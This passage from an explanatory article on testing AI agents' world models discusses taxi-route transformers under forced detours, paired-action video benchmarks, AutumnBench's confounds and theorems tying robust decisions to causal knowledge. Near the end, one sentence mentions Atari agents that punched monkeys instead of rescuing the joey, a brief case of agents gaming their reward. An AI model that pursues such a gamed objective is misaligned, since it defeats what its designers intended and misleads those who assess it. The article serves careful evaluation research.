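Removing an action can never raise the best achievable score, and adding one can never lower it, because the agent can ignore the new action. The tester should therefore recalculate the best achievable score for the new set of actions before attributing a drop to the agent.

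*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) changed the tools available to language-model agents. When one new tool did the work of two old ones, agents trained by reinforcement learning made fewer calls, showing that they had adopted the shortcut. Reversing the dependencies between tools was much more harmful, substantially reducing accuracy both for these agents and for agents trained on examples.

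A new action can also be a combination of familiar ones. *H3-World* (2026) describes a video model that generates game footage from written commands for the character and the camera. Training included 83 of the 135 possible combinations. The model correctly followed a command that combined a familiar character movement with a familiar camera movement, a pairing that was not in the training data. This one example doesn't show how often the model would succeed with the other untrained combinations.

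Sometimes a new set of actions mainly makes an agent's existing knowledge easier to use. *LiveCraft* (2026) replaced the keyboard and mouse with ready-made commands in its survival tasks. When the models received text descriptions of the world, this change raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 42.4 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 48.0. When they received screenshots, it lowered Opus 5.5's score by 5.8 points and raised the other three models' scores by at most 8.8. The models still had to find each target in the screenshots, so the commands removed only part of the difficulty.

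### Forcing a taxi off its route

To test whether an agent can recover, a tester replaces some of its chosen actions and lets it continue from the resulting off-policy states.

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them through a network of 4,580 intersections. Each route was a line of text giving the start, the destination and the compass directions between them. They trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them a map. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

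All three models did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn. They always made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination within the maximum length of a route. The table gives the percentage of valid routes:

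| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Even rare detours sharply reduced the success rate of the models trained on shortest routes. On a route of 40 turns, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn produces at least one detour about a third of the time. If the routes were about that long, a drop in success from 99% to 69% means that almost any detour caused a failure. The model trained on random walks was far more robust, having been trained on routes that wandered. With a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, its success rate fell to 51% when the forced turn was always the legal one to which it assigned the lowest probability.

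A high rate of legal turns is weak evidence of an accurate map because many different places allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

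### The map behind the routes

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of places and gave them to an algorithm that started from the real intersections. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

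Occasional random errors could also produce false streets, so Vafa and colleagues inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was. Random errors alone therefore did not explain the model's false streets, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

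Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the network and reached a different conclusion about this model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they identified the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also recover most of the connecting streets. To check whether the model used this information, they edited the activity to represent a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

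This model had learned a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. When the signal for the current position weakens, another intersection's code can override it, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made many turns and was still far from its destination, which hardly ever happened in training. Forcing unlikely turns creates this situation. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

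The models trained on shortest routes are better examples of models that give good directions without a coherent map. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position with 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had found the correct intersection 91% of the time in the same kind of model, but their figure is an average over rides, so busy intersections may have raised it. Both findings could be true of a model that tracks its position accurately only on common routes.

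Detour results also depend on how long the model has trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walk data for six passes, because performance was still improving after the single pass used in 2024. With random detours at 75% of turns, a standard transformer now produced valid routes 85% of the time. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95%, although the map drawn from its routes still had a few false streets.

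People show a similar effect of varied practice. In *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning* (Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor, 2024), people steered a ship across a grid with three keys, which moved it right, up-left or down-left. One group practised a single journey and another practised four. After 260 attempts, both groups found a shortest path about equally often, but only the group that had practised one journey did significantly worse on new ones. In a later experiment, each key press during training had a 20% chance of sending the ship in one of the other directions. People who practised only one journey this way coped better with new ones, so forced detours may be useful for training as well as testing.

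### Comparing two actions from the same state

A model can produce a convincing future while ignoring the action. To detect this, a tester takes two different actions from the same state and checks whether the model predicts how the results differ. The trolley predictor that gives ten centimetres for either push would fail this test.

The two actions have to lead to results that differ in something the model is asked to predict. In a particle simulation, *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) swapped the commands and found that 41.53% of the resulting pairs of images were identical, even though the particles had moved slightly differently. A model that predicts the same image for both commands is right in those cases, so a tester should leave them out.

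*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea to video generators. Each of its 319 tests starts from a real frame, filmed from a car or beside a robot arm just before something happens. The model receives this frame with two prompts that differ in one physical detail. For example, a car beside a van either accelerates hard or brakes hard. Neither prompt mentions the result, so the model has to predict whether the car ends up ahead of the van or behind it.

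Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges each pair of videos on four points:

- **Adherence:** the two actions differ visibly in the way the prompts describe.
- **Physics:** the videos match until the action begins, then diverge in a physically plausible way.
- **Environment:** the background is nearly the same in both.
- **Outcome:** the final states differ in the right direction.

Its judgements agreed with human ones 82.3% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paired score is the average pass rate on the four points:

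| Model | Adherence | Physics | Environment | Outcome | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49.2% | 42.6% | 69.7% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0% | 40.1% | 70.5% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 41.7% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 25.1% | 18.8% | 73.0% | 14.7% | 32.9% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20.4% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 10.7% | 27.0% |

The paired score makes weak models look better than they are. A model that returned the same video for both prompts would score 25%, because it would pass on environment and fail on everything else. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. Outcome better measures whether a model responds to the action, and those four passed on outcome in only 10.7% to 17.2% of pairs.

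The two best models scored only three or four points lower on outcome than on adherence. They often failed to show two suitably different actions, so many of their failures may come from not following the prompt rather than from wrongly predicting the actions' effects.

Cai and colleagues emphasise that models do much better when each video is judged separately. HunyuanVideo passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. Some of this gap is inevitable because both videos in a pair must be good, which would happen about 41% of the time if they passed independently. Both videos passed every separate check in 314 of nearly 2,900 pairs, and the outcome was wrong in just 8.3% of those 314. Most failures would therefore have been visible in a single video, but a tester needs the pair to find the rest.

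The models responded best to changes in how hard or how far something moved, producing the right outcome in 40.4% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for changes in where an action was applied and 15.3% for changes in its timing. The other three kinds of test changed the surroundings instead of the action, and of these the models did worst on friction, at 14.2%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models handle a change better when its effects are easy to see.

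### Teaching a model what actions change

Video models of robots tend to predict success even when the robot would fail, probably because most of their training data shows successful attempts. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model showed it lifting the carton cleanly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reduced this bias by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, carrying out the altered actions to see which ones failed, and training models on the results. On 484 failures kept for testing, models predicted success 80% of the time after ordinary training and 38% of the time on average after the new training. A model that always predicted failure would score 0% on this test, so the tester also has to check that the model still predicts success when the robot would succeed.

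Carrying out several actions from exactly the same state is difficult with a real robot, because someone has to put every object back. In November 2026, *Learning What Actions Change* introduced a training method, AFFECT, that avoids this. A robot plays freely with objects while a program adds small random changes to its movements and records them. Over many recordings, objects tend to move further when the robot pushes harder. AFFECT trains the model to reproduce these relationships in the videos it generates.

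For each feature u of the random change and each feature v of the video, such as a shift in average brightness, the method compares

average of (u − expected u) × v

in the recorded and generated videos, and penalises the squared difference. Suppose a model moves a block left whenever the real block moves right. Across all the recordings, the block may go left and right equally often in both sets of videos, so comparing averages of v would miss the error. The product with u has the opposite sign in the generated videos and reveals it.

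To find out whether the models had become more useful, the researchers had robot policies act inside the generated videos and compared their success rates with those on the actual robots (or, for the UR5e arm, in a simulator). The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect linear match:

| Robot | Video model | Ordinary training | With AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, one real arm | DreamDojo | 0.47 | 0.79 |
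| DROID, one real arm | Cosmos3 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| ALOHA-2, two real arms | DreamDojo | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| ALOHA-2, two real arms | Cosmos3 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| UR5e, simulated | DreamDojo | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| UR5e, simulated | Cosmos3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The models trained in the ordinary way learned from the same recordings, so the gains come from the added objective, not better data. Each correlation is calculated from a small number of policies and two tasks, so the individual figures are uncertain, but all six rose. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right, because a model that predicted half of every policy's true success rate would have a correlation of 1.

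The improved model also helped choose actions. On the simulated arm, picking at random among candidate plans succeeded 46.7% of the time. Choosing the plan whose generated video looked most successful raised the success rate to 60.0% with DreamDojo under ordinary training and 68.3% with AFFECT.

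## What else a score depends on: exploration, planning, difficulty and interface

An agent can have a world model that correctly predicts the effects of actions and still score poorly because it uses the model badly. Its score in a challenge environment depends on what it explored, what it inferred, how it planned and how the tester presented the task, so a low score alone doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

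Warrier and colleagues collected data on most of these influences in AutumnBench, where people scored about 90% and the best 2025 model 27.5%.

### How much of each world the agents saw

An agent is unlikely to learn a rule that it never sees applied. Each AutumnBench world is a program, so Warrier and colleagues could count how many of its "on" clauses a player triggered at least once while exploring. The treasure hunt has seven of these clauses, one for each arrow key and one for clicking on each of the three treasures. A player who presses all four arrows but never clicks on a treasure triggers four of the seven, or 57%.

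| Player | Rules triggered | Correlation between rules triggered and score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 0.02 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 0.40 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 0.34 |

Each model tended to score higher in the worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, although the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro just missed statistical significance. The correlations are modest, since even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in scores. They also don't show that wider exploration would raise a score, because a world with few rules is easier both to explore fully and to understand. People triggered nearly all the rules in almost every world, so there was little variation in their exploration to compare with their scores.

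Missed rules probably explain only a small part of the gap between people and models. Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules, ten percentage points fewer than people, but scored 25.6%. A single missed rule can ruin a test that depends on it, but missed rules would explain Sonnet's score only if it had missed the decisive rule in most of the worlds.

The count also tends to overstate what the agent has learned, because a rule counts as soon as its condition holds, even if the agent didn't notice the effect. Seeing a rule work once is rarely enough to identify it. The count leaves out objects' default behaviour, such as that of the noisy blue bar in the treasure hunt.

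### Clicks, resets and when to stop

People and models also explored differently. In a puzzle world where cells act as buttons, people clicked on an average of 76 different cells, and the models on 7 to 23. In one world without such buttons, people clicked on one cell on average and o3 on 11, contrary to Warrier and colleagues' statement that people tried more cells than every model in every world. This and the other exceptions in their figures fit their observation that people concentrated on actions that had an effect, while the models kept pressing all four arrows.

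People also reset the worlds more often than the models did. Resetting helps with experiments because the player can repeat a sequence of actions with one change. To look for such repetition, Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it. They found the longest series of actions that appeared in both in the same order, allowing gaps, and expressed its length as a ratio. For example, "up, up, click, left" and "up, click, right, left" share "up, click, left", which gives 3/4, or 0.75. The ratio averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 (o3) and 0.36 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the models.

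This looks like good evidence that people were testing hypotheses, but part of the difference may come from the display they used. It advances the world several times a second, and the software enters a no-op whenever the player does nothing. Someone who presses one key a second at five frames a second produces four no-ops for every key press. Two stretches of ten actions would then share at least eight no-ops, for a ratio of 0.8 or more, even if every key press was different. Warrier and colleagues deliberately kept no-ops in the comparison because waiting can be informative. Repeating the comparison without the automatic no-ops would show how much replaying people did.

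Another measure tracks how focused an agent's actions become. If H is the entropy of its recent actions in bits and K is the number of different actions among them, the normalised perplexity is

(2^H − 1) / (K − 1)

The value is 1 for an agent that uses four keys equally often, and about 0.06 for one that presses a single key 97 times in 100 and the other three once each. People had lower values than the models, both over their whole exploration and at the end of it, which Warrier and colleagues take as a sign of more effective learning. But an agent with a fixed wrong idea can also act in a focused way, so a low value doesn't show that an agent has learned anything.

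The agent also decides when it has explored enough. Sonnet's whole record, including the test, filled an average of 1.3% of its context window, so it rarely stopped for lack of space. More exploration of the same kind might not have helped much, though. After controlling for each world's difficulty, the length of the record was unrelated to the score for o3 and weakly related for Qwen.

AutumnBench doesn't penalise agents for exploring, so two agents with the same score may have needed very different amounts of experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action for this reason. ARC Prize distinguishes this "action efficiency" from the cost of computation, since a model can take very few actions but use expensive computation to choose them.

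### A perfect simulator that scored below people

Warrier and colleagues built an agent that runs the true program of each world, to see what an agent could achieve with a correct model. They describe its scores on masked frames and change detection as an upper bound for models that predict the next state. Yet it scored below people on all three tests, and its method for each test has a weakness, so having the true rules is not enough without a good way of using them.

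For masked frames, the agent runs the simulator through the recorded actions and picks the option that best fits the result. This works in a deterministic world, but in a stochastic one most simulated runs soon differ from the recording. If a cell moves in one of four directions at random and the recording shows nine of its moves before the mask appears, only about one simulated run in 262,000 matches all nine, and the agent makes only 10,000 runs. A person can start from the last full view and ignore how the cell got there.

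For change detection, it simulates the old and new worlds with the same random actions and reports the first step at which the grids differ. In a stochastic world, the grids can differ by chance before any rule has changed. The blue bar in the treasure hunt, for example, could differ between two runs of the same program. The random actions may also never trigger the change.

For planning, it searches through sequences of actions, starting with the shortest. Warrier and colleagues capped the depth and breadth of this search at 10, so it cannot reach a goal that takes more than ten actions. A 16 × 16 grid offers 261 actions at every step, because clicking on each cell counts as a separate action. They acknowledge that a learned policy could do better.

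An agent with a perfect model can still score low, as did the agent in LoCA that learned the new reward but never updated its values elsewhere. The language models in AutumnBench, however, may have scored low partly because they misunderstood the worlds. Sonnet's scratchpad, for example, contained wrong rules.

A direct check would be to put the world's program in the prompt before the test. A sharp rise in a model's planning score would mean it had mainly struggled to find the rules, while little change would mean it had struggled to work out what follows from them. Models that could read the programs in SCRATCHWORLD scored far higher than those that couldn't, but still made many mistakes, so models probably have both difficulties.

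With an explicit world model, the tester can take planning out of the comparison by supplying the policy. Reka's *WorldModelGym* provides a trained, frozen policy for each of its tracks, and everyone who submits a world model has to use it, so differences in score can come only from the models. The policy has to be competent, because a random one collects the same rewards whatever it observes, and the tester couldn't use it to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The tester can't supply the policy for a language model whose knowledge shows only in its choices.

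### Goals that random play can reach

Some tasks are easy enough to solve without a model. Warrier and colleagues measured this by running an agent with no memory about 50 times in each world, for up to 1,000 steps. At each step, the agent chooses with equal probability among the four arrows, a no-op and a click on a random cell.

On the planning tasks, the agent reached the goal with an average probability of 0.399, though it always succeeded in nine worlds and never in 13. Its average is this high partly because the software checks the grid after every step, so the agent succeeds even if the right pattern appears only for a moment.

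Success in one of the nine easy worlds is therefore almost no evidence of a correct world model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen each solved nine planning tasks, but the overall score doesn't show whether those tasks were in the nine easy worlds. Success in the 13 worlds where random play always failed is much more informative, and a tester could report it separately.

Another option is to rescale the scores as Blüml and colleagues did for Atari, but with a perfect score in place of the human expert's. Opus 4.6's planning score then falls from 55.8% to 26%. Its masked-frame score, for which the random score is one in six, falls from 44.2% to 33%. The rescaled planning score may be too low. If Opus used far fewer than 1,000 steps, it should be compared with random play of the same length, which would reach fewer goals.

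Chance affects change detection differently, because the agent can't report a change it hasn't triggered. Random play always triggered the change in 24 worlds, after an average of 295 steps across all the worlds, but never in two. In those two, an agent could understand the old rules perfectly and still score zero because it never tried the one thing that had changed.

A change to the rules can make a task harder or easier, and neither the simulator nor the random agent shows by how much. To account for this, a tester can train a new agent in the changed version, as Witty and colleagues did with Amidar, or choose changes that make the task easier.

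### One attempt against twenty

Comparing the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts with a single attempt by a model can create a gap even when the humans and the model are equally able. Suppose that every attempt at a problem has a 40% chance of success, whether a person or a model makes it. The human score on a problem will be 100% if at least five of the 20 attempts succeed, which will happen about 95% of the time. The model, with one attempt at each such problem, will average 40%, about 55 points below the human average.

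People may well have succeeded much more often than that, but the 80th percentile can't show it. Warrier and colleagues could make the comparison fairer, while still allowing for uneven effort, by running each model 20 times and taking the same percentile, or by publishing the average human score next to the current one.

Scores in ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the choice of human reference, because they are based on the squared ratio of human to agent actions. If an agent takes 20 actions on a level, raising the human figure from 10 to 15 lifts the agent's score from 25% to 56%, even though it has played no better. Under ARC Prize's original rules, extra efficiency on one level couldn't make up for a loss on another, so a person could easily beat the reference on every level but one and still score below 100%.

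A single attempt also leaves the ranking of the models uncertain. Sonnet solved 15 of the 43 planning tasks and o3 solved 14, so chance could have reversed their order. For a model that solves 30% of 43 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

### A moving display and a page of colour names

People saw the worlds as coloured grids that changed three to eight times a second. The models received each grid as rows of colour names, and their worlds stood still until they chose an action. This gave the models unlimited time for each action, which should help in a puzzle, but it may also have hidden something that people could see immediately.

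In 25 of the worlds, objects move or change by themselves. A person who pauses for a second will notice this. A model has to choose a no-op to see it, because otherwise every movement comes straight after one of its own actions and looks like the result. Sonnet wrongly attributed the blue cell's movement to the arrow keys. A person watching the cell move on a screen would probably not have made this mistake.

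The form of the input can greatly affect a score. *Physion* (Bear et al., 2021) compared people's predictions about physical scenes with those of many models. Networks that received the physical state directly came closest to human judgements, while those that received only images were much less accurate than people. Bear et al. concluded that the main difficulty was extracting the physical facts from the images. Those networks are old, but the distinction between extracting facts from a scene and predicting what happens next still applies. A model given AutumnBench's text doesn't have to recognise colours, but it still has to group the cells into objects and find what has moved between one grid and the next. A tester could measure the effect of the input format by giving people the text version, or by giving both the text and image versions to a model that accepts images.

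The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On a subset of the problems, Warrier and colleagues found that one model's score ranged from 0.06 to 0.26 depending on the prompt. That range is wider than the 12-point gap between the best and worst of the five 2025 models on the whole benchmark. Scores on a subset vary more by chance, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, comparing models under one prompt may partly measure how well that prompt suits each model.

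The published prompts contain at least two things that could mislead a model. The instructions for the planning test state that exploration is over and give a goal, but end with the reminder "you are exploring the environment". A model that takes this literally may keep experimenting when it can no longer reset the environment. The prompts also state that the model can see only the most recent states and should use its scratchpad as memory, but Warrier and colleagues report that every request included the full history. Nobody has published a test of how much either sentence matters.

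### The correlation with programming ability

If AutumnBench measures something general, models that do well on it should also do well elsewhere. Its rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified suggests that they do, at least in programming. Warrier and colleagues consider this consistent with world modelling carrying over to software engineering, where a model also has to learn how a system behaves by interacting with it, but they warn that the samples are small.

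With six models, a correlation of 0.89 means that the two rankings differ by two swaps of neighbours, one between Sonnet and o3 and the other between the two Gemini models. Of the 720 ways to order six models, 12 match a given ranking this well or better, so a random ordering would do so about once in 60 tries. That would be fairly strong evidence if it were the only comparison, but the published table contains 16 correlations, one for each pairing of four outside benchmarks with four AutumnBench scores, which makes one high value less surprising. The table also includes a correlation of 1.00, between planning and a test of command-line work, that is based on only three models.

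A more basic problem is that newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, which would produce a high correlation even if the two tests had nothing specific in common. Warrier and colleagues point to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the correlation with AutumnBench is only 0.26. If general ability explained everything, this figure should be higher. But the figure depends heavily on Qwen, which came second in mathematics and last in AutumnBench. The correlation for the other five models is 0.70. Six models are too few to show that AutumnBench is more closely related to programming than to mathematics.

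Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Claude Opus 4.6 scored one point higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% against 74.6%), but 14 points higher on AutumnBench. A prediction of Opus's AutumnBench score from its programming score would have been very inaccurate. A better test would compare many models of similar general ability, or the same model before and after training that improves only its programming.

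### Controls for a sound test

A tester can separate most of these influences from the quality of the agent's world model by adding a few reference results:

- An oracle, which acts on the true rules. If it fails, the task demands more than a correct model or the oracle uses its model badly, so its search needs to be at least strong enough to reach the goals. Giving the true rules to the agent itself is a useful variation, because its own planning then stays the same.
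- A random agent with the same number of steps as the agent under test. Tasks that it often solves should count for little. A fixed strategy that needs no model, such as reporting every change very late, belongs in the same comparison.
- An agent trained on the changed version. If it scores well, the task is possible and can be learned, so difficulty alone can't explain another agent's failure. If it scores badly, the tester can't tell whether the task is too hard or the training went wrong. For a language model, the equivalent is to let it explore the challenge environment before scoring it there.
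- A human reference, based on the same kind of input, number of attempts and statistic as the model's score. Where the inputs have to differ, the tester can try more than one form on each side.
- Repeated runs, with several prompts that differ in wording but not in content. These show how much of a score is luck or phrasing. They don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 43 worlds, which takes more worlds to reduce.

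## What success under changes implies about causal knowledge

Even with all of these controls, an agent may score close to the best possible in the changed environment. Two theorems support a version of the conclusion that such an agent has learned the environment's causal structure, but they assume success under far more changes or goals than a benchmark includes.

### What observation leaves open

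The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about cause and effect on three levels. In a kitchen with an extractor fan and a window that sometimes steams up, the three levels look like this:

- **Observation:** When the fan is running, how likely is the window to be steamed up?
- **Intervention:** If someone switches the fan on, how likely is the window to steam up?
- **Counterfactual:** The fan ran tonight and the window steamed up. Would it have stayed clear with the fan off?

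Answers on one level usually don't settle questions on the next. Suppose the fan runs on half of all evenings, and the window steams up on 80% of those evenings and on 20% of the others. At least three kitchens fit these figures:

| What connects the fan and the window | Chance of steam if someone switches the fan on |
|---|---|
| A faulty fan blows steam at the window | 80% |
| A sensor starts the fan when the window steams up | 50% |
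| Cooking makes steam, and the cook usually runs the fan while cooking | 50% |

More evenings of watching would make the 80% and 20% more precise but could never show which kitchen this is. Switching the fan on by hand on random evenings would show whether this is the kitchen with the faulty fan. To tell the other two kitchens apart, someone could steam up the window with a kettle and see whether the fan starts. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

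*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) applies this to world models. A model that learns only to predict recorded events can pick up correlations without learning what a different action would have done. A convincing continuation of a video is therefore not evidence that the model can predict interventions.

A model trained on recorded actions can make large errors in predicting the results of deliberately chosen actions if a hidden variable influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. Song and Cai (2027) simulated this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. The trained model's average squared error was 0.043 without the hidden influence and 16.3 with the strongest one, while a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. They also proved that more recordings of the same kind can't remove this error.

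An agent that explores for itself has an advantage over one that learns from recordings, because its actions don't depend on anything hidden from it. But it can intervene only on what its actions affect, so no amount of exploring could separate the switch from the lamp.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, started from the agent's success and asked what it must have learned. Their proof makes several assumptions:

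- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, connected by a causal graph.
- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't change any of the variables that determine its payoff. Classifying a patient's illness fits this description, but steering a robot doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every version of the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed before it decides, but can't practise in the changed version.
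- The agent does well under every "local" intervention and every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or reversing it. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with set probabilities.

"Doing well" means having low regret. If U is the payoff, π is the agent's policy and π\* is the best policy for that version of the environment, the regret is

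δ = (average U under π\*) − (average U under π)

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under every such change, an observer who knows the payoff function can recover the causal graph and all its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. This covers every variable that influences the payoff, including those the agent never sees. The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities and payoffs cancel exactly. If the regret is small instead of zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

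Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge each patient's risk well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a cook has to serve guests either stew or salad without looking in the pot. Hot stew earns 10 points, cold stew 0 and salad always 5. With the burner lit, the stew is hot with probability p, which the cook knows to be 0.9. An observer can discover p as follows:

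1. The observer announces that someone will light the burner. The cook serves stew, which is worth 10p = 9 points on average.
2. The observer announces that someone will replace the stew with cold stew. The cook serves salad.
3. The observer announces a lottery. With probability q someone will light the burner, and otherwise someone will replace the stew. The stew is now worth 10pq points on average, so the cook should switch from salad to stew when q reaches 1/(2p).
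4. The observer tries many values of q and sees the switch at 0.556. This means that p = 1/(2 × 0.556) = 0.9.

The same procedure also gives the probability of hot stew with the burner off. If the two probabilities differ, the burner affects the stew. The observer can then work backwards from the payoff, through the stew and the burner, to whatever controls the burner.

The observer can estimate p less precisely from a cook with some regret. If the cook can lose up to half a point on average, the switch could come anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1. If the cook can lose up to 5 points, always serving salad is acceptable, and the observer learns nothing about p.

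Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions. A causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

### Agents that take many actions

The assumption of a single decision excludes game-playing programs, robots and most other agents that researchers test in altered environments. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, but did not prove this. The later theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows how to recover transition probabilities from an agent's choice of goals, covers agents that act over many steps, but it concerns new goals in an unchanged environment.

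This proof also uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a stove's igniter lights the gas on 70% of attempts, and the agent knows this. The observer sets it a goal that it can meet by making ten attempts and getting either at most r flames or more than r, and it has to choose which to aim for. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. An optimal agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of flames, which here is 7. From this switch, the observer can conclude that the igniter works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and goals with more attempts would narrow the range.

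The theorem assumes a limit on how badly the agent does at any of these goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke this assumption, each failing completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, although a 20-state environment is very small.

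The original theorem applies only when the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state.

The recovered model also leaves out some causal structure. If the fan and the window always change in the same time step, the transition probabilities can be identical whether the fan affects the window or the window affects the fan. An agent can pursue any goal in that kitchen without knowing which is true, but it needs to know if someone disconnects the fan. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. By this reasoning, success in AutumnBench's planning tests, which keep the old rules and add a goal, is evidence that an agent has learned accurate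 transition probabilities, but not necessarily the full causal graph.

### From the theorems to a benchmark

Benchmarks fall short of these assumptions in several ways, most obviously in the number of changes. The theorem of Richens and Everitt uses every mixture of local interventions, while AutumnBench has three tests for each world. If the observer only lights the burner and the cook serves stew, the observer can conclude only that p is at least 0.5. Even that conclusion assumes that the cook is choosing well, because a cook who serves stew every evening would do the same.

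The choice of changes matters as well as their number, because the proof depends on changes that alter the best decision. Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong doesn't alter the best decision, so success there reveals little about what else the agent knows. A tester learns more from changes that require different behaviour, provided the agent can find out what has changed.

Training on similar variants also weakens the evidence. The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so an agent with low regret under every change must have the causal information even if it trained on all of them. But an agent trained on a few variants can learn a separate response to each, and a test that uses only those variants can't distinguish it from an agent that has learned the structure they share.

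Regret in published tests is also rarely low, and it is often unknown because calculating it requires the best achievable score, which many benchmarks don't report. The best published AutumnBench score is probably far from optimal, and even GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is measured against the number of actions people took, not the fewest possible.

The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which was not obvious with the Atari agents that punched monkeys instead of rescuing the joey.

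Finally, an observer may be able to recover a model that the agent doesn't use. Someone can work out the length of the lunar day from a printed tide table, but the table doesn't contain a model of the moon. Similarly, a long enough list of the right decision for every lottery would let an observer recover p, even if the cook only looked up each answer. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

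One way to test whether an agent uses a model is to edit its internal state, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently to such edits is already behaving as if it had a causal model. This is a strong objection to assuming that the agent will respond consistently, but a weaker one to an experiment that measures the response, because the taxi network could have ignored the edit but rarely did.

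### Good orbits, wrong forces

The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues shows how an agent can succeed in new situations without the expected causal structure. It learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for unseen systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, so it passed a test with changed states. But when the researchers trained it further and searched for a formula behind the forces it predicted, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

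These formulas might have come from a poor search method, so Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to a simple predictor that used the true masses, positions and velocities. The method recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The information was therefore sufficient, and the errors came from the transformer's answers.

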